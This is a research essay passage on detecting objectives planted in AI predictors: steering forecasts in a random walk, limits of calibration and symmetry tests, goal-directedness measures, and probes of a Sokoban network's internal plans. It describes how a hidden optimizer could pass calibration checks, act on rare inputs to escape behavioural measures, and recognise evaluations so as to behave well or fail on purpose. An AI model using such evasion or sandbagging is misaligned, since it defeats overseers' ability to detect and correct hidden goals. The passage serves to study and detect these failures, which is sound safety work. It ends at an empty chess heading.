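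However, this network is a thermostat and not an optimizer, because it never compares alternatives. An optimizer with the same outputs would calculate the expected distance from g after the next step for each of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and output the one with the smallest distance. It would output 3/4 to the left of g and 1/4 to the right. All three give an expected distance of 1 at g, so it would need a rule that breaks the tie in favor of 1/2. The two networks make a useful pair because a detector of search should flag only the optimizer.

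### What a calibration check allows

Perdomo shows that much stricter calibration checks have the same weakness. A multicalibrated predictor's forecasts must be right on average within each of many specified groups. He proves that efficient algorithms can find such predictors no matter how the forecasts influence outcomes, as long as the outcomes stay within a bounded range. Someone who looked only at the resulting data might conclude that the predictor was just very good and had no influence on the outcomes.

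Perdomo also shows that calibration can be a poor guide to accuracy. In his example, the true probability is always one percentage point closer to the middle than the announced one. A predictor that alternates at random between 1/2 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated but has a squared error of about 0.25. A predictor that announces 0 or 1 is slightly miscalibrated but has a squared error of 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer outcomes, which Bengio and colleagues want to prevent.

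An objective can also work through a person who acts on the forecasts, even when the forecasts don't affect the event. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert, such as a financial analyst on commission, who benefits from some of a client's decisions. It illustrates the calibration test with weather that has an 80 percent chance of staying the same from one day to the next. A truthful forecaster would announce an 80 percent chance of rain after a rainy day and 20 percent after a dry one. But the forecaster could instead announce 60 percent for two of the 80 percent days and one of the 20 percent days. It would rain on 60 percent of such days, so the forecasts would pass the calibration test.

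Jain and Perchet prove that, for a broad class of processes, calibration allows this kind of blurring in the long run but not exaggeration. Blurring would be a second kind of planted objective, and it would be easier to detect because, unlike steering the walk, it reduces accuracy. In the weather example, it raises the expected squared error from 0.16 to 0.24, so comparison with a more accurate forecaster would reveal it.

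Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 asking the predictor for forecasts about an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. To try this on the walk, suppose z moves right half the time when nobody announces a forecast. Then 1/2 is the only correct answer at every position, and a predictor that still answered 3/4 would be wrong. But a planted optimizer could answer the imagined question correctly and steer only when it expected people to see its forecast.

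### A symmetry test with a known blind spot

Consequence-invariant training gives us another test. Reflect the walk so that right becomes left, z becomes −z, and every announced q becomes 1 − q. Under the prior that Bengio and colleagues assume, the reflected world is exactly as likely as the original. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore give a move to the right from z the same probability as a move to the left from −z. If we write the bias as b(z) = q(z) − 1/2, this means

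b(−z) = −b(z), and in particular b(0) = 0.

| Position z | Target at 3: b(z) and b(−z) | Target at 0: b(z) and b(−z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 and 1/4: fails | 0 and 0: passes |
| 1 | 1/4 and 1/4: fails | −1/4 and 1/4: passes |
| 3 | 0 and 1/4: fails | −1/4 and 1/4: passes |
| 4 | −1/4 and 1/4: passes | −1/4 and 1/4: passes |

A predictor with its target at 3 fails the test only at positions from −3 to 3. Outside that range, its forecasts at z and −z are exact mirror images. Deployment data would contain few visits to some of the revealing positions, since z spends less than 1 percent of its time at −1. Querying the predictor directly is better, and here a single query about position 0 is enough.

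A predictor with its target at 0 passes the test everywhere. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and other objectives pass in the same way. A predictor could steer z toward whichever of 3 and −3 is nearer. It could also output 3/4 to the right of 0 and 1/4 to the left, which would eventually drive z far to one side. Both rules satisfy the equation. The test can detect a preference for one side over the other, but it would not help if the harmful event were "z ends up more than 100 steps from 0".

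Bengio and colleagues also describe a version of the walk on a ring, in which a random shift moves z after deployment. A consequence-invariant predictor can't distinguish the shifts, so it can't steer toward any particular position. Its bias would have to be the same everywhere on the ring, and a predictor with its target at 0 would fail this test because b(−1) = 1/4 and b(1) = −1/4. But the ring version detects this target only by changing the world. On the original walk, the mirror test still misses a positive control with its target at 0.

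The test can also flag a predictor that has no target, such as one that outputs 0.51 everywhere, perhaps because of a small training error. Bengio and colleagues present their symmetry as a specification rather than a practical test of a network's behavior, because someone first has to find a symmetry that moves the events of interest. This is easy on a line with a left and a right, but it is much less clear what the mirror image of an election or an epidemic would be.

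### Rewarding forecasts for their outcomes

So far we have written the steering predictor by hand. To make something closer to an ordinary inference network, experimenters would have to train the objective into it. Researchers do not seem to have published a predictor that they deliberately trained to steer outcomes toward a target of their choice, although one may exist under another name. The recipes that follow are therefore mostly proposals, and several break the rules that Bengio and colleagues set for training a Predictor.

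One could let the predictor run the walk and reward it for keeping z close to g. Perdomo mentions the similar option of replacing the usual squared error with a loss that falls as the chosen outcome becomes more common. Neither method rewards accurate forecasts. A forecast of 0.99 moves z as effectively as a forecast of 0.75, so the trained predictor might make false forecasts that a calibration check would catch.

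Adding a penalty for inaccuracy would fix this, but it would also change the forecast at g. The distance after the next step is 1 whatever the predictor forecasts there, while the squared error is lower for 1/4 or 3/4 than for 1/2, so training would favor one of those extremes. z would still spend 1/3 of its time at g and 7/9 within one step of it. But with the target at 0, b(0) would no longer be 0, so the trained predictor would fail the mirror test that the handwritten one passes. If we used only the trained version as a positive control, we would miss the blind spot.

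After this kind of training, the experimenters know what they rewarded and can check that the predictor steers, but they don't know whether it represents g and compares forecasts by their effects. Two hidden units are enough to solve the walk without search, so it would be surprising if a network learned to search here. Search would be more useful in a larger world with obstacles and a target that changes between runs.

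When forecasts influence the event they predict, rewarding accuracy alone can instead lead a forecaster to exaggerate whatever is already more likely. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes there is no such influence. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, drops this assumption and lets a forecast pull the true probability p toward itself. Suppose p starts at 0.6 and moves a quarter of the way toward the forecast. Without the audits that Chan also models, his formula for a squared-error score gives a best forecast of 0.65, which raises p to 0.6125.

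Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast strictly between the extremes is almost never a fixed point. If we apply a squared-error score to the formula in their bank example, the best forecast is that a run is certain. That forecast makes a run 94.6 percent likely, even though nobody chose a run as the goal. Experimenters who use this method know they have rewarded predictability, but they still have to work out which outcomes that favors.

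### Choosing checkpoints by their results

Selection can create similar pressure even when the loss doesn't reward influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had a simple predictor forecast two random quantities that both averaged zero. If it forecast more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable at the next step. Such a forecast added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step but removed the other quantity's entire variance at the next.

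Predictors trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never gave up present accuracy to make later forecasts easier. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this addition, the learners often made that trade, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent.

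They also simulated a news service in which a small network predicted what users would click. Population-based training made the network more accurate, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. They tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's influence mostly benefited another. This largely removed the effect in the simple test but didn't work well in the news simulation.

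This is the closest published case to a planted objective in a predictor. The selection favored low future loss, and the forecasts changed accordingly. But Krueger and colleagues didn't choose an outcome for the predictor to bring about, and the predictor in the simple test learned only two numbers, too few to implement a search.

We could plant a target g in the random walk by keeping the predictors whose walks stayed closest to it. A single round of selection might find only lucky errors, such as a network that happens to output 0.6 when the walk is to the left of g. Repeated copying and retraining could strengthen the steering. We would know the selection rule and could measure the steering, but we would not know whether anything inside the network represented the target.

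### Training on biased forecasts

Another option is to fine-tune an accurate predictor on forecasts whose probabilities have each been shifted in whichever direction would help bring about a chosen outcome. The experimenters know every change they made. They hope the network learns the purpose of the changes, but it might learn only to give high probabilities on certain topics.

Testers could distinguish a network that uses its forecasts to reach g from one that learned a habit by asking questions where the same goal calls for the opposite shift in the forecast. In the random walk, they could tell the network that forecasts now have the reverse effect, so that announcing q moves z right with probability 1 − q. When z is left of g, a network that uses its forecasts to reach g should now announce low probabilities, while one that learned a habit would keep announcing 3/4 and push z away from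 g.

Some evidence from language models suggests that training on outputs can instill something broader. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained only with a prompt that cast the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When the researchers removed that prompt or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, the shift toward the trained belief was still 44 to 88 percent as large. Models trained to believe that they were incapable also answered "I don't know" more often on unrelated tasks, and a difference in knowledge didn't explain this. These were beliefs about the model itself, so the result only weakly suggests that training on biased forecasts could instill a goal.

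Experimenters could also train a network to imitate a forecaster whose goal and method they know, such as the optimizer that compares 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. However, the network might copy the forecasts without learning the search. Kim and colleagues' transformers, for example, matched the performance of some search algorithms without closely matching their choices.

For a Scientist AI, the way the teacher's forecasts are recorded in the training data also matters. The Predictor should learn to predict the forecaster if 3/4 is recorded as what a forecaster announced at position 1, but it learns to announce 3/4 itself if 3/4 is recorded as the correct answer for that position. Training one network on each version would produce a positive control and a closely matched negative control, provided that separating reports from facts works as Bengio and colleagues intend.

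## Can a network's outward behaviour give away a planted objective?

The thermostat and optimizer versions of the steering predictor output the same probability at every position, so a test that uses only inputs and outputs can't be used to determine which version searches. It might still show that their outputs serve an objective, and perhaps which objective.

Three measures look for a goal directly, whereas the mirror test looks only for a broken symmetry.

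### How well does a goal predict the choices?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in treating a system as having goals when this helps us predict what it does. The paper's score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much this helps prediction.

To compute MEG, pick a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. Then imagine a family of agents that pursue U with varying skill. Each agent has a rationality parameter β and chooses option d with a probability proportional to

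exp(β × expected utility of d).

At β = 0 the agent picks uniformly at random, and as β grows it takes the best option more and more reliably. "Maximum entropy" means that each agent behaves as randomly as it can while still achieving its level of utility, so the model assumes nothing about the system beyond its pursuit of U. MEG takes the agent that best predicts the real system and compares it with a uniform guess:

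MEG = max over β of the average of [ log P_β(actual choice) − log(1 / number of options) ].

In tasks with several steps, the agents also take later steps into account, and the score adds up over all the decisions.

Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two options, and U ranks one above the other. If the system always takes the better one, an agent with a very high β predicts every choice almost perfectly. A uniform guess gives each choice a probability of 1/2, so MEG is 1 bit. If the system takes the better option 90 percent of the time, the best-fitting agent does the same, and

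MEG = 1 + 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits.

If a system takes the better option 50 percent of the time, no prediction beats the uniform guess and MEG is 0. A system that always takes the worse option scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this score by arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success.

They also prove that MEG is 0 whenever the system's choices can't affect U. MEG will therefore fail to detect an objective planted in a predictor in any test where nothing responds to the forecasts.

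On the random walk, z does respond to the forecast. Here the forecast is the choice, limited to 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and U is higher the closer z is to the target g after the next step. Away from g, one forecast is uniquely best and the steering predictor always gives it, which scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. At g all three forecasts tie, so the score is zero. The predictor spends a third of its time at g, so it averages about 1.06 bits per tick.

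A neutral predictor that always announces 1/2 has a MEG score of exactly 0. Whatever values we give the positions on either side, 1/2 is never better than both of the other forecasts, so no such goal predicts the predictor's announcements better than a uniform guess does. MEG can therefore distinguish the two predictors, although both pass a calibration check.

This works only because we defined U over positions. If U rewarded accurate forecasts instead, a Predictor working as intended would get a high score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that with a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so they say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. Testers have to decide which outcomes in the world a hidden goal might concern, and if they omit the right one, the score may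 be misleadingly low.

### What happened when the goal was known

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent tries to reach a goal at the end of a cliff edge while wind sometimes pushes it toward the cliff. They knew what reward each policy was meant to pursue, so the policies can serve as positive controls for a goal detector, although they did not plant a search in a network.

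In one experiment, researchers computed optimal policies for goal regions of different sizes. They scored each policy against its true reward. They then scored it again without that reward, by training a small network to find the utility function that gave the policy the highest score.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward | Highest MEG found by searching over utility functions |
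|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal was a single square, the search found a reward that explained the policy's behaviour less well than the true reward did. The search can get stuck, so its result is only a lower bound. When the goal was a larger region, the search found a reward that explained the behaviour better than the true one. The optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better. MEG correctly indicated that these policies had a goal, but the best-fitting goal was not the one they were built to pursue.

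The other experiment mixed random moves into a policy. The score for the true reward was 2.4 with 10 percent random moves and 0.2 with 50 percent, both far below the 37.8 for an optimal policy with a single goal square. The scores may be this low because MEG's imaginary agents make harmful mistakes less often than harmless ones, whereas these policies made both equally often. At 10 percent random moves, the search over utility functions still found a score of 26.1, so a planted optimizer that makes a few random errors might look almost aimless when scored against its true goal but strongly goal-directed when scored against a wrong one.

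### Random rewards against random policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid naming a goal by drawing goals at random. They treat a policy as a table that lists one action for every state. Their measure compares two ways of generating such a table:

G(π) = P(π | draw a random reward function, then optimize for it) / P(π | draw a policy at random).

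Suppose a world has two rooms, A and B, and an agent can stay or move at each step. There are four policies, so a random draw produces each with probability 1/4. Each room then gets a random reward. If B's reward is higher, the best policy is to leave A and stay in B. If A's is higher, the best policy is to leave B and stay in A. Each of these two policies is optimal half the time, so each has a ratio of 1/2 to 1/4, or 2. Always staying and always moving are never optimal, barring ties, so both have a ratio of 0.

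In the earlier choice between two options, the ratio is 1 for both because random rewards favor them equally. The measure can be informative only when actions in different states have to fit together.

Larger worlds have too many policies and reward functions to enumerate, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by each method and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of having come from a random reward, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4. They also use a version with sparse rewards, where only a few states matter, because they expect sparse rewards to produce policies that look further ahead.

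They first tried this on 10,000 small worlds, each with ten states and four actions. They found the optimal policy for half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. The best clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which optimized policies did less often. In worlds with less structure, the optimal policies were spread so evenly that they were hard to distinguish from random ones.

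The next test used a taxi game with 500 states. The classifiers could identify which kind of reward the training policies had come from, so Xu and Rivera tried them on other policies. The classifiers rated those produced by Monte Carlo tree search about as goal-directed as the ordinary trained policies. This is the closest any of the three measures has come to a test on a known search, although the classifiers were given only the moves the search chose.

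The classifiers did poorly on the negative controls. When Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings hardly changed. When they replaced about half of the actions that kept the taxi in place with actions that moved it, the policies scored higher than the originals. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring something else, such as how often a policy keeps the taxi in place.

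They also applied their idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B, but those classifiers used the model's activations rather than its behavior. The classifiers predicted whether fine-tuning had scored every token or only a few, which is a very different task from finding a goal.

The ratio also fails to distinguish the steering predictor from the neutral one on the random walk. The expected value of the next position changes linearly with the forecast, so when the rewards are random, the best forecast is always 1/4 or 3/4, except in an exact tie. A predictor that announces 1/2 anywhere is therefore never optimal. The steering predictor announces 1/2 only at g, but that is enough to give it a ratio of 0, like the neutral predictor. To separate them, we would need the version of the measure that also counts nearly optimal policies.

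The measure can be used without naming a goal, but it relies on an assumption about what goals are like. It gives every state an independent random reward, or only a few states in the sparse version. An objective like "make readers trust the forecaster" might correspond to a complicated pattern of rewards across many states, which random draws would almost never produce. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that rewards defined over human concepts would be more realistic.

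### Effort relative to ability

A low score on either measure could mean that a system has no goal or that it pursues one badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. Their score compares what a system achieves with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return with these capabilities − random return).

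A score of 1 means full use of the system's capabilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

Researchers tested language models in Blocksworld, a text environment with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. Each measurement was noisy, but the model could measure as often as it liked. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers separately asked it to work out the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

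In an invented example with four blocks, a randomly chosen pair is 15 centimeters high on average, and the best pair is 17. The simulated builder averages 16.8 but the model's own towers average 16.2, so the model scores 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that was much worse at measuring would also score less than 1 if it used less than its full ability.

In a second task, the model received the block heights and had to design two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build them, despite occasional random actions and irrelevant excerpts from Wikipedia. The fourth combined all of this with noisy measurement.

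Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially on tasks that required measurement. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks and didn't simply follow their performance. Telling one of the models to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

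These experiments measured how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, and none of them planted an objective. Everitt and colleagues note that a model may have other goals from fine-tuning, such as keeping its answers short. A low score might therefore reflect a competing goal or, just as easily, carelessness.

With a planted case, experimenters could define the return by the planted goal, g, instead. They would first measure how well the network can bring about g when asked, and then how far it moves the outcome toward g when nobody asks. If the network hid its ability when asked, the estimate of that ability would be too low and its score might rise above 1. Everitt and colleagues treat such a score as a sign that they have misjudged the system's capabilities.

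### An optimizer that seldom acts

All three measures are poor at detecting rare behavior. Suppose a planted optimizer picks the option that serves its goal on 1 percent of inputs and picks at random on the rest. It then serves the goal 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The table assumes the system can pick the right option every time.

| Choices that serve the goal | MEG, bits per choice | Capability-conditioned score |
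|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| 50.5% (acts on 1% of inputs) | 0.00007 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 1 | −1 |

For a rare optimizer, MEG shrinks with the square of how often it acts. Testers would need about 40,000 choices before a goal-serving rate of 50.5 percent was two standard errors above 50 percent. If they knew what triggered the optimizer, they could include the trigger in U, which would raise MEG to 0.01 bits per choice. Ten triggered inputs would then be fairly convincing, because ten random choices all serve the goal only about once in a thousand times. But testers looking for a hidden goal usually don't know the trigger.

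The ratio measure would probably miss this optimizer too. Its exact form counts rare states as much as common ones, but the result also depends on whether the rest of the table fits the same reward. In practice, Xu and Rivera rely on classifiers. If changing 70 to 80 actions in a table of 500 states barely affected the classifiers' ratings, a goal that operates in three or four states is unlikely to affect them either. The Blocksworld score would stay the same unless a block task happened to trigger the optimizer.

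More testing won't help if the optimizer can recognize a test. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a system with a misaligned goal could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety evaluation, when this serves its goal.

Testers can sometimes do better by designing situations in which a particular goal would show. Arghal and colleagues did this with the language model GPT-OSS-20B, which had to move through small mazes to a goal square. The model did about equally well when they rotated or reflected a maze. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves took it toward the key. In mazes with two equally short paths, it collected a useless key in about 67 percent of runs.

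Nobody had planted a goal of getting keys, and the model may just have a habit of treating keys as useful. But the design would suit networks with planted goals. A tester could change one thing that matters only to the suspected goal and see whether the behavior changes with it.

Even well-designed experiments may not identify the goal. Arghal and colleagues summarize earlier work showing that experiments can do so in principle, but only if the system is a perfect optimizer that generalizes perfectly, the environment is fully observable, and testers can redesign it freely. They doubt that language models meet these conditions. They also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between the real world and a system's internal model of it limit what testers can infer from its behavior. In the random walk, for example, a predictor with a target of z = 3 that reads every position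 as two lower than it is will steer toward 5, just as a predictor with a target of z = 5 that reads positions correctly would.

### Is there a fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

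Some of their arguments concern cases in which goals make no difference to behavior. A mouse looking for cheese where there is none may wander just like one that doesn't want cheese. A stone that "wants" cheese acts like any other stone. If every path leads into a black hole, a mouse that wants to reach it can't do better than one that moves at random. MEG gives 0 in such cases, and the capability-conditioned formula gives 0/0, because the best possible return equals the return from acting at random. I don't think this is a serious problem, because MacDermott and colleagues already say that MEG measures evidence for a goal and that a lack of evidence doesn't mean there is no goal.

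Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, food in general, or cheese now but not tomorrow. We can always add another condition to a goal, so any finite set of observations will fit many versions of it. They also argue that the calculations become intractable once agents respond to each other, since each must model the other's reasoning.

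Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system solves the problem, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal and part of a goal may lie in the environment. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. I find this experiment unconvincing. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the fault may lie in the classifiers, and Crayton's language model recovered full policies from weights that could not be told apart using simple statistics. Sorting data points into two classes is also quite different from pursuing a goal.

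Planting a goal removes part of the objection. In the handwritten steering predictor, g is a number that we chose and can change, so we can check whether a detector reports a target at 3 when we put it at 3, and how often it finds the planted target across many networks. We also write the rule by which the world responds to forecasts, so we can avoid having agents model each other endlessly.

Even when experimenters know a network's true goal, a narrower goal may predict its behaviour better, as happened with the policies in CliffWorld. Experimenters should therefore score whether a detector finds some goal separately from whether it finds the right one.

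Planting an objective by training brings the ambiguity back in another way. If experimenters reward a predictor for keeping z near 3 in worlds where z is always positive, the reward fits both "stay near 3" and "stay near whichever of 3 and −3 is closer", and the predictor might learn either goal.

A detector's score also depends on what its users already know. If they choose U because they know where g is, the result is weak evidence of how well they would do with a goal they had to guess. The people running the detector should therefore not know the planted goal, and should have to commit to a set of candidate goals before they see the network. This would make the measured sensitivity more reliable, but only for goals like the planted ones. With an unplanned optimizer, there is no record to check against, and if two goals predict the same behavior in every situation testers can create, testers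 can't use behavior to choose between the two.

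## What do networks that learned to plan on their own look like inside?

Since behavior alone can't show whether a network searches, researchers have to look inside it. They have made the most progress with networks that play games, because a plan in a game is a list of future moves, which researchers can compare with the moves the network goes on to make. One well-studied network plays the puzzle game Sokoban and another plays chess. Both learned to work out future moves, even though nobody wrote a search into them.

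### A Sokoban player that gains from waiting

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC on this game with model-free reinforcement learning, so it learned from rewards alone, with no separate model to predict the results of its moves. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers, runs through them three times before every move, and carries its activations from one move to the next.

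Guez and colleagues argued that the network plans, citing behavior such as its ability to cope with unfamiliar layouts and to solve more levels when given extra time before moving. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a close copy and found that six extra steps of computation at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. But extra computation might also help a network that only applies rules of thumb, so these results don't show that the network contains a plan.

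### Reading the plan with a probe

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for the network's plan. For each square on the board, the probes had to predict which way the network would next push a box off that square (up, down, left or right), or that it never would. The correct answer depends on moves the network hasn't made yet, so the researchers let it finish each level before labeling the earlier positions.

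Each probe received only the 32 activations that one layer of the network stores for a square. It multiplied them by five sets of weights, one for each answer, and chose the answer with the highest total. A probe this small can't do much planning of its own, but it might get many squares right from simple clues, such as a box next to a target. Bush and colleagues therefore trained a second set of probes on the picture of the board alone, and these did far worse. So the network's activations contained information about its future moves that a linear probe couldn't get from the picture.

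When Bush and colleagues drew the probe's answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When they made the network wait for five steps, the arrows predicted what it later did more accurately.

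Taufeeque and colleagues tested a similar probe on difficult levels, where a greedy player gets stuck. The probe correctly predicted at least 90 percent of the box moves 50 steps before they happened.

They also investigated why the network sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. During these circles, the probe's predictions improved by 0.96 points per step on an accuracy scale of 100, compared with 0.60 at matched moments elsewhere. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles, so most of the circling seems to give it time to plan. A behavioral test that counts wasted steps would treat some of the network's most intensive planning as aimless movement.

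### Changing the plan

A probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. Researchers use causal interventions to test whether it does, changing the activations and observing whether the behavior changes as expected.

Taufeeque and colleagues did this by making the smallest change that raises a probe's reading to a chosen level α. If h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights for, say, "up", the new activations are

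h_new = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / |p|².

For example, with h = (3, 1) and p = (1, 2), the reading p·h is 5. Each copy of p added to h raises the reading by p·p = 5, so raising it to 30 takes 5 copies, which gives (8, 11). The researchers also set the readings for the other answers to zero. If the network uses the plan that the probe reads, it should now move up.

The researchers tried this with several probes. The F1 scores below measure how well each probe predicts, and a score of 100 would mean no misses and no false alarms. The "best case" column counts the intervention as a success if any of the alternative moves worked without an obvious dead end.

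| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that worked, average | Interventions that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target gets the next box | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts fairly well, but intervening with it hardly changes what the network does. A detector that relied only on probes would therefore be misleading about which information affects the network's behavior.

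Bush and colleagues made simpler interventions in levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and its weights for the desired direction at the start of the long one. In the network's last layer, this made the player take the long route in 98.8 percent of attempts and push a box along the long route in 80.6 percent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent, respectively. The 27.8 percent rate is surprisingly high, which shows why interventions need controls too.

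Bush and colleagues redirected the player easily, while Taufeeque and colleagues mostly failed. One likely reason is that Bush and colleagues built levels with an alternative route ready to use and changed many squares at once. Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult levels and changed only the player's current square, which left the rest of the old plan in place.

Bush and colleagues found further evidence that the network uses these plans by examining 50 versions of it saved during training. The benefit from waiting appeared together with the readable plans. These findings don't show how the network arrives at a plan. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. They had used a probe to look for a value for each plan, without success, and had seen the network consider different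 plans at different times but never at the same time.

### The plan in the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, revised that conclusion by reading the weights of the same network. Its memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with one number per square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means the network will push a box right from there. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves further ahead, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

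To check these labels, they erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the success rate fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the box channels directly redirected the network in 86.3 percent of cases, slightly more often than the earlier probe had. The probe had put some weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

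The network builds and revises its plan with small grids of weights called kernels, which it applies at every square. For example, if a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 6, the network has to push the box right from each of squares 1 through 5.

1. Kernels that respond to the picture put a positive number in the "box right" channel at square 1, where the box stands, and at square 5, next to the target.
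2. A forward plan-extension kernel copies the number from square 1 to square 2, while a backward one copies the number from square 5 to square 4.
3. The two segments grow until they meet at square 3, and the route is complete.

Other kernels extend a route around corners, but their weights are smaller, so routes tend to continue straight where possible. In effect, the kernels encode how each move changes a box's position, although nobody trained the network to model this.

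If square 4 is a wall, it produces a negative number there, and the backward kernel copies that number to squares 3, 2 and 1, which cancels the route. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking. In one large level, a route growing backward from the target continued straight past a turn and hit a wall. The route was then erased back to the turn, and the correct route replaced it. When they forced the negative numbers at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this test in 512 levels, on routes that had suddenly weakened next to a negative number. Removing the negative number preserved the route in 85.1 percent of cases in the channels for distant moves, but only in 48.9 percent in the channels for the next few moves, where negative numbers also have other functions.

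One of those jobs is to choose between routes. When two directions compete at the same square, each reduces the other's activation, so the one that is slightly stronger soon suppresses the other completely. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one within a couple of steps. After the researchers removed the weights that connect the competing directions, both routes stayed active.

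So the network contained competing plans that probes had missed. This was a false negative on a real network, and the researchers discovered it only because they went on to read the weights. They also found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points, so the algorithm isn't specific to one training run.

### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer?

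Taufeeque and colleagues write that their work answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They point to the network's planning process and the values it assigns to plans.

Those values differ slightly from the reward used in training. The reward falls by 0.1 for every step, so a network that had fully learned it would favor routes for being short. This network instead tends to choose whichever route connects first, which is usually the shortest because routes grow at a limited speed. To separate the two preferences, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter.

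The evidence for the search half of Hubinger and colleagues' definition is strong. The network generates partial plans, extends them with something like a model of its moves, abandons those that fail and chooses among the rest. The evidence for an explicitly represented objective is weaker. The same number represents a route and ranks it, and the researchers infer from how targets and walls affect this number that it works as a value. A more convincing test would change only the objective, as one can with a planted search, for example by editing the kernels that respond to the picture so that routes grow backward from another kind of tile. If the network then planned routes to those tiles just as well, its search and its objective would be separate parts.

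Some of the network also remains unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. The network sometimes saves steps by leaving one box to work on another, and they can't say how it decides when to do so. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change which plan the network chooses, for no apparent reason. These gaps matter for ruling out a second objective, because a thorough account of how a network solves its task can leave out other things it computes.

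### Look-ahead in a chess network

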